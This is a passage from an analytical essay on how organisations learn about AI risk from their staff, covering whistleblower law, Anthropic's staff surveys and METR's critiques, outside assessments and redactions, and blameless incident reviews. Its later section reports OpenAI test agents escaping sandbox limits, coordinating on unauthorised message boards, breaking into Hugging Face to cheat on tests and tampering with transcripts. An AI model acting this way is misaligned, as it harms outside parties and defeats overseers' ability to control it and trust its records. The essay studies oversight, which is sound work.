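The inspector general's office repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018. The figure in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) looks better, but it also includes harm that hospitals detected through other kinds of monitoring, so the two results aren't comparable. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of the events, and it was unclear whether they had caught another 16%. Medical record reviews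 had flagged 54% of the events that hospitals caught. Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, so the main problem from 2012 remained.

Pilots certainly have better protection from blame, which is the usual explanation for the contrast with aviation. But a pilot who has left her assigned altitude also knows that she has done so, because she can compare her altitude with the assigned one. She also benefits from reporting it, while a nurse who files a report only gets more paperwork. An AI company that wants reports from its staff should probably begin with a list of what to report. "Report any safety concern" leaves each engineer to decide whether a model's false claim that tests had passed was a concern or just a bug. "Report any case where a model misdescribes its own work" is easier to follow, and the company can later check a sample of transcripts to see what share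 of such cases people reported.

### AI workers who raise concerns

Research on technology workers agrees with the older studies of silence, and suggests that noticing a problem is often easier than getting it resolved. For the 2023 paper *It's about power*, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had had at work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance and privacy. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't get their concerns resolved, because they needed the job (or the visa that came with it) or because the company had reasons to carry on. Widder and colleagues concluded that training people to spot ethical problems isn't enough if they have no power to act on them.

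Another study from 2023, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* by Sanna Ali and colleagues, looked at people whose job was to raise such concerns. Doing so was still a personal risk for them. They struggled to get attention as a launch approached, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on.

Both studies are dated in that most participants were not working on models that can run by themselves for a day. The participants were also volunteers, and neither study checked their accounts with their employers. But the obstacles they describe, such as product managers' impatience in the week before a release, have little to do with the technology, and there is no obvious reason why more capable models would reduce them.

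### Exit agreements and the right to speak

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing company shares they had already earned, which for some were most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares.

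OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not enforce the ban on criticism, with an exception for agreements that bound both sides. The clause could have done harm even if nobody lost shares, because such a threat works by making people keep quiet, and the company wouldn't have needed to carry it out against those who kept quiet.

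In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could break federal rules by discouraging staff from talking to regulators.

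California has since filled part of the gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They may not prevent employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to show that the danger is illegal. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

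The protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator clearly qualifies, but an engineer who works on the product and sees something alarming may not. California's general law still protects her if she reports what she reasonably believes to be illegal. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Someone who thinks a company is careless in ways that don't create such a risk would have to argue that it had broken one of its legal duties, such as the duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

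The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, covering contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and requires larger employers to have confidential reporting channels. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. A report must still concern a breach of EU law, so these protections don't fully meet the objection in the 2024 letter.

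In May 2025, a bipartisan group of US senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect workers nationwide, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even when no law forbids the conduct behind it. It would also stop companies from making people sign away those rights in employment contracts.

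### Whether anyone uses the channels

Even with these laws, an engineer who has something to report may still not report it. Every hospital in the 2012 study had a reporting channel, and staff used it to report about one in seven cases of harm. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee reports either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers harm that hospitals already knew about. They were required to report 15 of those cases to the authorities, and they reported five.

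SB 53 should eventually provide some figures for AI. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports employees make under the law. The first number will be hard to interpret. If it is zero, California's AI companies may have had no catastrophic dangers to report, or their staff may not have known that they qualified, or they may have expected that reporting would get them labelled negatively and quietly end their careers. A higher number isn't necessarily bad news, because it may mean, as in Edmondson's study of nurses, that staff are more willing to report.

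A company could get a rough estimate of its reporting rate sooner by using failures already in its logs. It could ask the people involved whether they noticed anything beforehand and whom they told, then ask those who told nobody why they kept quiet.

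## Staff surveys and interviews in AI companies' risk assessments

A company writing a risk report can ask selected staff what its models can do, rather than wait for an employee to come forward. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026, is the best-documented case, because METR obtained the questions and published a detailed critique of them.

### Sixteen answers about one model

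Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have to show that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Automated tests could no longer determine whether one model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to the model's system card, a document describing its tests and their results.

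The survey asked whether the model was more likely than not to become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted those five individually. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with the model being a replacement, and some, for example, doubted that it could manage a week-long task even with human help. According to the system card, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, rated the model less highly. The published result was that 0 of 16 believed the model could be made into a replacement.

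That summary was not quite right. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after follow-up, and that one person didn't answer.

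Anthropic's explanation is still believable, because cognitive pretesting tends to show that people read phrases like "drop-in replacement" in several ways. The company also said openly that its case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model, and it wrote the sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required.

### What METR objected to

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rates the staff survey's small sample of 16 respondents as a minor problem and its answer choices as a significant one. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was one in a thousand had to choose the same option. The responses therefore don't show which view was typical, and a risk report that calls the danger very low needs that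 information.

METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately, even with better options. Its own experiments had found that people misjudge how much AI helps them. It was especially sceptical when people who had hardly used a model guessed what it could do with better tools.

The survey's wording was another minor issue. Its title named the safety level at stake, and a statement in bold at the top said that staff's answers were one of the main inputs on ruling that level in or out. The heading of the table with the key question described things a replacement could do "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". This wording encourages people to agree that the model falls short, much as a buyer who suggests that an iPod has no problems encourages the seller to agree. Staff also knew which answer would cause less trouble for the release.

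METR thought the follow-up could also have biased the result, since employees may feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than on a form. It said it had no reason to expect strong pressure in this case, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Even without any pressure on respondents, following up only the worrying answers corrects mistakes in one direction. For example, if 4 of 16 people think a model meets the threshold, and one of those four and three of the other twelve misread the question and give the opposite answer, the survey will show six worrying answers, three of them mistaken. Calling those six people and correcting the mistakes leaves three worrying answers, which is closer to the true figure of four than six was. But nobody calls the person who gave a reassuring answer by mistake, so any remaining error makes the model look safer. The company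 could also catch that mistake by calling the other ten people, which would take an afternoon.

METR's broadest criticism was that the question itself could miss the risk the threshold was meant to catch. A model could speed up AI research enormously without replacing any researcher, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Staff could then truthfully say that the model was no substitute for a junior colleague, even though that risk was already growing.

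METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

### What "0 of 16" can support

If a share p of comparable staff think the model meets the threshold, the chance that none of 16 randomly chosen people does is

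(1 − p)¹⁶

If 17% of such employees disagreed, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 16 randomly chosen employees did. So even if every answer was accurate, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as one in six disagreeing. The real uncertainty is larger because the 16 people weren't a random sample. If the first answers were the honest ones, 5 of the 16 (31%) disagreed, with a 95% range from roughly 11% to 59%.

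These figures show how many employees think the model could replace a researcher, not the probability that it could. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16, and a reader might have mistaken a substantial risk for a negligible one.

Anthropic ran similar surveys for the models before and after. The details below for Opus 4.5 come from its system card, and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from extracts in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

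| Model | Staff surveyed | First answers pointing to a replacement | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users | 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | None thought it had crossed the threshold |
| Opus 4.6 | 16, deliberately more varied | 2 said already, 3 said likely within three months | None, after contacting all five |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 said already, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | The answers as given |

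The Opus 4.5 survey was better in some ways. Participants spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work and took notes. Anthropic also decided beforehand that it would rule the threshold out if fewer than half of the participants believed the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median productivity gain was less than threefold. It set no such rule for Opus 4.6. Under the earlier rule, the first answers about Opus 4.6 would have passed, since 5 of 16 is less than half and the median respondent reported a doubling. Anthropic worded the question a little differently in the two surveys, but it could probably have published all five worrying answers and reached the same decision.

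It came close to doing this with Mythos Preview. The company wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", but that it hadn't held one. Readers could see the raw answers and the company's opinion of them separately, which is much better than seeing only the corrected total.

Heavy users know a model best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic surveyed a broader sample of staff for Opus 4.6. People who seldom use a model have less experience to base their answers on. It would make sense to survey both groups and report their answers separately.

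### A better version of the survey

METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of what access each person had to the model and for how long. These changes would take very little effort, and changing the answer options would probably help most.

Research on questioning people suggests a few more changes. Besides pretesting the question, the company could follow up a random sample of the reassuring answers along with the worrying ones, or follow up every response that contradicts itself. The second option would include anyone who reported a large speed-up but called a replacement unlikely, since that combination is as puzzling as the answers from the people Anthropic did contact. The survey could also include a few calibration questions, such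 as how many of 20 week-long tasks the model will finish without help.

It would also help if someone outside the company collected the survey forms. An employee who gives her employer a worrying answer can expect a message about it, which may make her less candid in the next survey.

### Feeling faster and being faster

The same surveys asked staff how much more productive the model made them. For Opus 4.6, the reported increases ranged from 30% to 700%. Respondents may do very different work or mean different things by productivity.

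METR's doubts about such estimates come from a randomised trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't measure time properly for people who ran several AI agents at once. Between 30% and 50% of the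 developers told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were presumably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the new estimate probably understated the benefit.

The researchers learnt about the missing tasks by asking, since the timing data could not have shown them. Respondents gave good accounts of what they had chosen to leave out, even though people like them misjudged their own speed by 39 percentage points. An assessor can rely more on staff's accounts of what they did and saw than on their estimates of how much difference it made.

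That advice would still apply to a much larger survey. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work. If none of 349 randomly chosen people held some view, probably no more than about 0.9% of the whole group would hold it, compared with 17% for a sample of 16. But a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. If everyone overestimates the time they save, the average of 349 answers will still be too high.

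In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and examined records of how employees used its programming tool. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports that staff used Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them about 50% more productive. They also said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. This complicates questions about speed, because someone who uses AI to build a small dashboard they wouldn't otherwise have built has produced more without saving any time.

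Anthropic asked employees for their names on the survey form. Because the company sells Claude, employees who give their names have some reason to call it useful, but they also have some reason to call it limited when a survey is about whether Claude is too dangerous for its current safeguards. Social desirability bias could therefore raise estimates of Claude's abilities in one survey and lower estimates of the same abilities in another. Nobody has measured either effect at Anthropic. A company could test for the upward bias by leaving the name field off half the forms.

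By the autumn of 2026 the estimates had become much larger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. They voted with emoji reactions, which show the voter's name on Slack, so they could see their colleagues' votes before choosing. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

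The two figures could both be right, because they measure different things. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 55% of a company's work went twelve times faster and the other 45% didn't speed up, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. That 45% might be waiting for training runs to finish or deciding what to try next. These percentages are invented, and METR didn't reach its estimate this way, but they show why a risk report shouldn't treat a typical employee's sense of her own speed-up as the company's speed-up.

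### When an outsider asks the company

In its early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR mostly checked a case that the company had already written. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic set out its evidence and METR looked for gaps. Anthropic answered follow-up questions partly in writing and partly in conversation, which brought out more non-public evidence and led both sides to revise their documents. During this exchange, Anthropic withdrew its assurance that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, after what it called internal miscommunications.

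When a company receives a written question, the person handling it asks a colleague, who may ask someone else. The reply summarizes what several people thought the question meant, and any of them can make an honest mistake. METR's persistence worked because it asked for specifics, so someone had to go back to the people who had run the training. When METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report, it could draw on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from a previous review and discuss the new evidence with the company's staff in a shared Slack channel.

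METR extended this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents working inside each company could act against its wishes. The companies completed questionnaires, shared non-public evidence and let METR test internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence was published, but they couldn't edit the conclusions.

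To get four competitors to take part, METR also agreed not to announce it if a company dropped out. It sent them drafts as a courtesy and removed some details. METR acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies had shaped the process. Letting companies leave quietly was probably a sensible concession for a first attempt. But it means that readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left, and a company with something bad to hide has the most reason to leave.

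In October 2026 METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's latest risk report, on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was again that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that readers of the public version could not see.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

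The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They also used surveys of employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

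Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

A graph of test scores can show that progress has sped up but not why, so the interviews mattered most as evidence about the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that AI had led the staff to try far more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because they took too long to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of how much was due to AI, which shows that the 80% is METR's own judgement rather than a report of something the company knew.

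Fifteen interviews are enough to learn how a research team works, but they can easily miss a problem that few people know about. If 5% of staff knew of a problem and would all mention it, an assessor who interviewed 15 staff at random would have a 54% chance of hearing about it. If 1% knew, the chance would be 14%. An assessor improves these odds by choosing people based on what they worked on and asking each one who else to see.

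METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the spring, METR had warned that asking whether models could replace people could miss how much they accelerate R&D, which had become the main issue half a year later.

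The August report also shows how a public summary can leave out a company's uncertainty. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence is close to what an earlier section called shading, since it is literally defensible but gives a firmer impression than the evidence allows. It did reflect Anthropic's best guess, because the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

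### Who controls what the assessor can publish

Companies have given METR more access over time, but METR has not always been able to publish more of what it learns.

| METR's work in 2026 | Company's power over publication | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | No redactions and no veto |
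| Frontier Risk Report | Could withhold its non-public evidence, or leave silently | No important redactions except those METR noted |
| November assessment of Anthropic | Could redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In November, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of how fast the company's methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material, and did so at the top of the report.

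Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, because a detailed account of how a leading company trains its models could speed up its rivals, which people worried about the pace of AI should not want. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. But the company that decides what is too sensitive also benefits when embarrassing evidence stays private, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a given redaction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the redactions were worth accepting to get the report, and that Congress should subpoena the full version. That would let someone other than Anthropic's chosen assessor check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

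The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter anyway. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant.

### Does the assessor hold back too?

An assessor that needs a company's permission to come back faces the pressures that Blair and colleagues describe in their work on sensitive questions. It knows who will read its assessment, what that reader would like to hear, and what it could lose by writing something else. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

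Conflicts of interest over money are a smaller worry than those over careers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It does accept free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because few employers hire people with these skills, and most of the best-paid jobs are at the companies under assessment.

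METR's published record suggests that it assesses Anthropic independently. It publicly called Anthropic's survey inadequate when Anthropic could still have vetoed the review. In November it announced that most of its best evidence was missing, and that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold the company said it hadn't. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check ended before METR had reached any conclusion, so METR had no finding to suppress, but a less candid assessor might not have mentioned it.

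This evidence is one-sided, because readers can see only what METR decided to publish. They can't see whether someone softened a criticism in a draft or avoided a question that might have made a meeting tense. METR's spring review had one good safeguard: Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. The silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report made a veto harder to notice.

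Sharing drafts also creates an imbalance like the one in the survey of 16 staff. A company that reads a draft has more reason to point out mistakes that make it look worse than mistakes that make it look better. METR handled this well in May. After Anthropic saw the draft and planned corrections to its own report, METR removed two objections from its review, including the one about the missing answer. But it also published the original version, and told readers to prefer it.

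Readers can also compare an assessor's official statements with what its staff write elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wasn't one of the report's authors, wrote on her own blog that Anthropic appeared to have already passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". METR's formal review called this "plausible". The difference may only reflect dates, since the review covered models from July and Cotra wrote in November. Still, reading both helps show how worried an assessor is.

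### Assessors who work in the building

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company equipment, desks in its offices and the use of internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. In its announcement, the company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures that Anthropic now publishes itself, including how it allocates computing power.

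An embedded assessor's biggest advantage in getting honest accounts from staff is that she doesn't depend entirely on arranged interviews. She can read what people wrote before they knew an outsider would ask, and can notice when the person the company sends to discuss a test isn't the one who ran it. If an engineer tells her that a model never misreported its results, she may be able to check the engineer's old messages the same day. An employee who wouldn't confide in a visitor may also confide in her after they have had lunch together for three months.

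Assessors' closeness to the company also creates problems. An employee who wants to talk privately can't easily do it in the company's office or on a company laptop that may record the conversation, so she needs a way to reach the assessors that her employer doesn't run. The assessors will also get to know the people they are judging, and may come to share their assumptions or feel reluctant to embarrass them. Changing the team every year or so would help, as would using assessors from more than one organisation, because a company would find it harder to shut them all out over a critical report.

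Embedding an assessor in an AI company won't make the public better informed unless the rules on redaction change. The more she sees, the more of her evidence will be confidential, and the more readers will have to take her word for it. She could reduce the problem by publishing two estimates, one based only on public evidence and one on everything she saw. Readers could then see how much the confidential evidence changed her estimate, and in which direction.

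## Incident reviews: who was asked, what they said and what came out later

An incident review usually begins with the records, since logs and chat messages can disappear within days. Investigators copy them, build a timeline, and list everyone who saw a warning or made a decision. They then interview those people, ideally one at a time and before they have discussed the failure as a group, so that one person's account doesn't change what another remembers. The witnesses check a draft for mistakes, and the organisation decides how much of it to publish.

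Records can show that an engineer closed an alert at 3:12 a.m., but rarely what she thought it meant, what else she was dealing with, or why she decided not to wake anyone. Investigators have to ask her, and her answer depends partly on who is asking. After a serious incident, companies often give this job to lawyers, partly because American law can then keep the interviews confidential. The lawyer normally starts by warning the employee that he represents the company, not her, and that the company may tell the authorities what she says. The warning is fair, but it does little to encourage her to volunteer a mistake.

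### Blameless post-mortems

Software engineers developed a kind of review that is meant to make such admissions easy. John Allspaw, who ran engineering operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described it in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), and Google's engineers published their version in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The usual rules are these:

- The company decides in advance which events need a review, such as any loss of data or any failure that its monitoring missed. Calling for a review is then not an accusation.
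- The people involved describe what they did, what they saw, and what they expected to happen. Nobody punishes them for an honest mistake.
- The written review explains why each action seemed sensible at the time and doesn't accuse any person or team.
- Every repair on the resulting list has a named owner and a deadline.
- Other staff can read the review and learn from it.

Allspaw argues that engineers who see a colleague punished leave details out of their own accounts, so managers know less about how the work is really done and the same failure becomes more likely. Blame also tends to end an inquiry too early. For example, reviewers may stop once they have called an engineer careless for approving an agent's twelfth permission request without reading it, even though her replacement will probably do the same by the end of a long evening.

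There is little evidence that these rules make people more candid. In Google's annual surveys of software teams, respondents who describe a blame-free culture also tend to report better performance, but happy teams may simply rate everything highly. Edmondson's hospital study found more detected errors in better-led units, which fits Allspaw's argument, but it covered only eight units. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned teams to blameless or ordinary reviews and compared what people disclosed.

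In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report their errors, kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry safety group. Denmark changed several rules at once, so the protection may explain only part of the increase. The figures also don't measure how frank the reports were.

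Critics object that if nobody is to blame, nobody is responsible. Allspaw answers that an engineer who breaks something takes responsibility by explaining it fully and helping to prevent a repeat. This is convincing when she has mistyped a command, but less so when an executive has read a warning and accepted the risk to meet a deadline, because he had time to think and the power to choose differently. A no-blame rule that protects junior staff from their managers can also keep the managers from being held responsible for decisions like this.

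The usual compromise, known as a just culture, is to forgive honest mistakes, coach people who take risky shortcuts, and punish only recklessness. But somebody has to decide which of these an action was, and a witness can't be sure what the decision will be when she is interviewed. Aviation deals with this by having accident investigators look for causes and a separate authority decide on penalties. An AI company could do the same on a small scale by barring its reviewers from any part in discipline and barring the people who handle discipline from seeing the interview notes.

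### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for information that would help them cheat on the tests.

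The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August is mostly about the agents, but a few sentences describe what the company's staff noticed and did.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What they did, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents that were exchanging messages during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
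| 5 July | Responders looking into an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Shut the service down and made repairs; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

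The responders knew about the agents' messages on 27 June. Yet OpenAI writes that when staff were repairing the damage on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of the message board or of how much the agents' communication mattered. So the company had the information two weeks before the attack, but it didn't get from the people on call to the people in charge. The responders may have left it out of their notes, mentioned it in a ticket that nobody read, or told a manager who thought it was harmless. Each of these would need a different fix, and nobody can tell from the agents' transcripts which one happened.

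The decision on 27 June is just as hard to judge, because OpenAI gives no reason for it. The on-call staff may reasonably have thought that strange behaviour was normal in a test of hacking ability. They may have doubted that they had the authority to stop the test, or worried about delaying a release.

OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is a false alarm. This should help responders who are unsure. It will help less if they are confident that the behaviour is normal, because they can still call the alert false, or if they are afraid of holding up a release. Outsiders don't know why staff let the test continue in June, so they can't tell whether the new rule would have changed that decision.

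OpenAI doesn't name any of these people, referring only to "on-call response staff" and "an internal team", as a blameless post-mortem would. But a blameless post-mortem protects people so that they will explain their thinking fully, and OpenAI has published no such explanation. It may have collected one privately. The company says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents and that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says outside lawyers took part in the response, and that the experts retained to help the lawyers included the security firm CrowdStrike. Any interviews the lawyers held could stay confidential permanently.

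### Nine researchers, asked about the agents

OpenAI also invited in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The three investigators answered seven questions about the agents, such as how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and the events in May were out of scope.

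On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI asked them back and provided a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a stage of a project, but they learned from the extra material on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had been giving the others work.

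They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, asking what they thought of the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the datasets together. They didn't set out to learn who had made which decisions, but two of the answers they report are revealing.

One researcher said that OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed requests from strangers on the message board. METR couldn't pursue this, but OpenAI's own report supports it, saying the company believes the behaviour came from training with an official collaboration tool. The explanation would have been hard to find from the transcripts without someone who knew about the training.

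The other answer came from several researchers, who said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR doesn't report when the researchers first knew this, which an investigator who was free to ask about decisions would have asked next. They may have discovered it only in July, while reading old transcripts. But if they already knew in May, several people understood the pattern weeks before the attack, and the investigator would then need to ask whom they told.

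The transcripts had limits even as evidence about the agents. The investigators had too many to read in six days, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They also found that agents had tampered with small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Judging by the published evidence, I don't think this undermines the main findings, but it is evidence against the common assumption that logs, unlike people's memories, are infallible.

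METR also says that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls in the report's drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

### The employees who had warned executives

A month later, journalists found the kind of testimony missing from both reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article of 29 September, reports that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The journalists had seen the messages.

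The emails are strong evidence in one respect, because they were written before anyone knew about the attack and hindsight can't have coloured them. They also show that somebody spoke up, so this failure differs from the silence that Milliken and colleagues found. According to the article, executives answered the two employees, although its opening says they ignored them. The executives had read the concern and put the schedule first, which is arguably worse than missing an email.

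Other parts of the story depend on the employees' word. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes the passage where they say that OpenAI added no security measures as a result. The employees weren't authorised to talk to the press, and people who take that risk usually feel strongly about the subject. They also chose what to show the journalists. A general warning about monitoring doesn't prove that anyone foresaw agents attacking another company, and large organisations receive many warnings about things that never happen. To judge the executives fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar emails they received that spring and what happened to the others.

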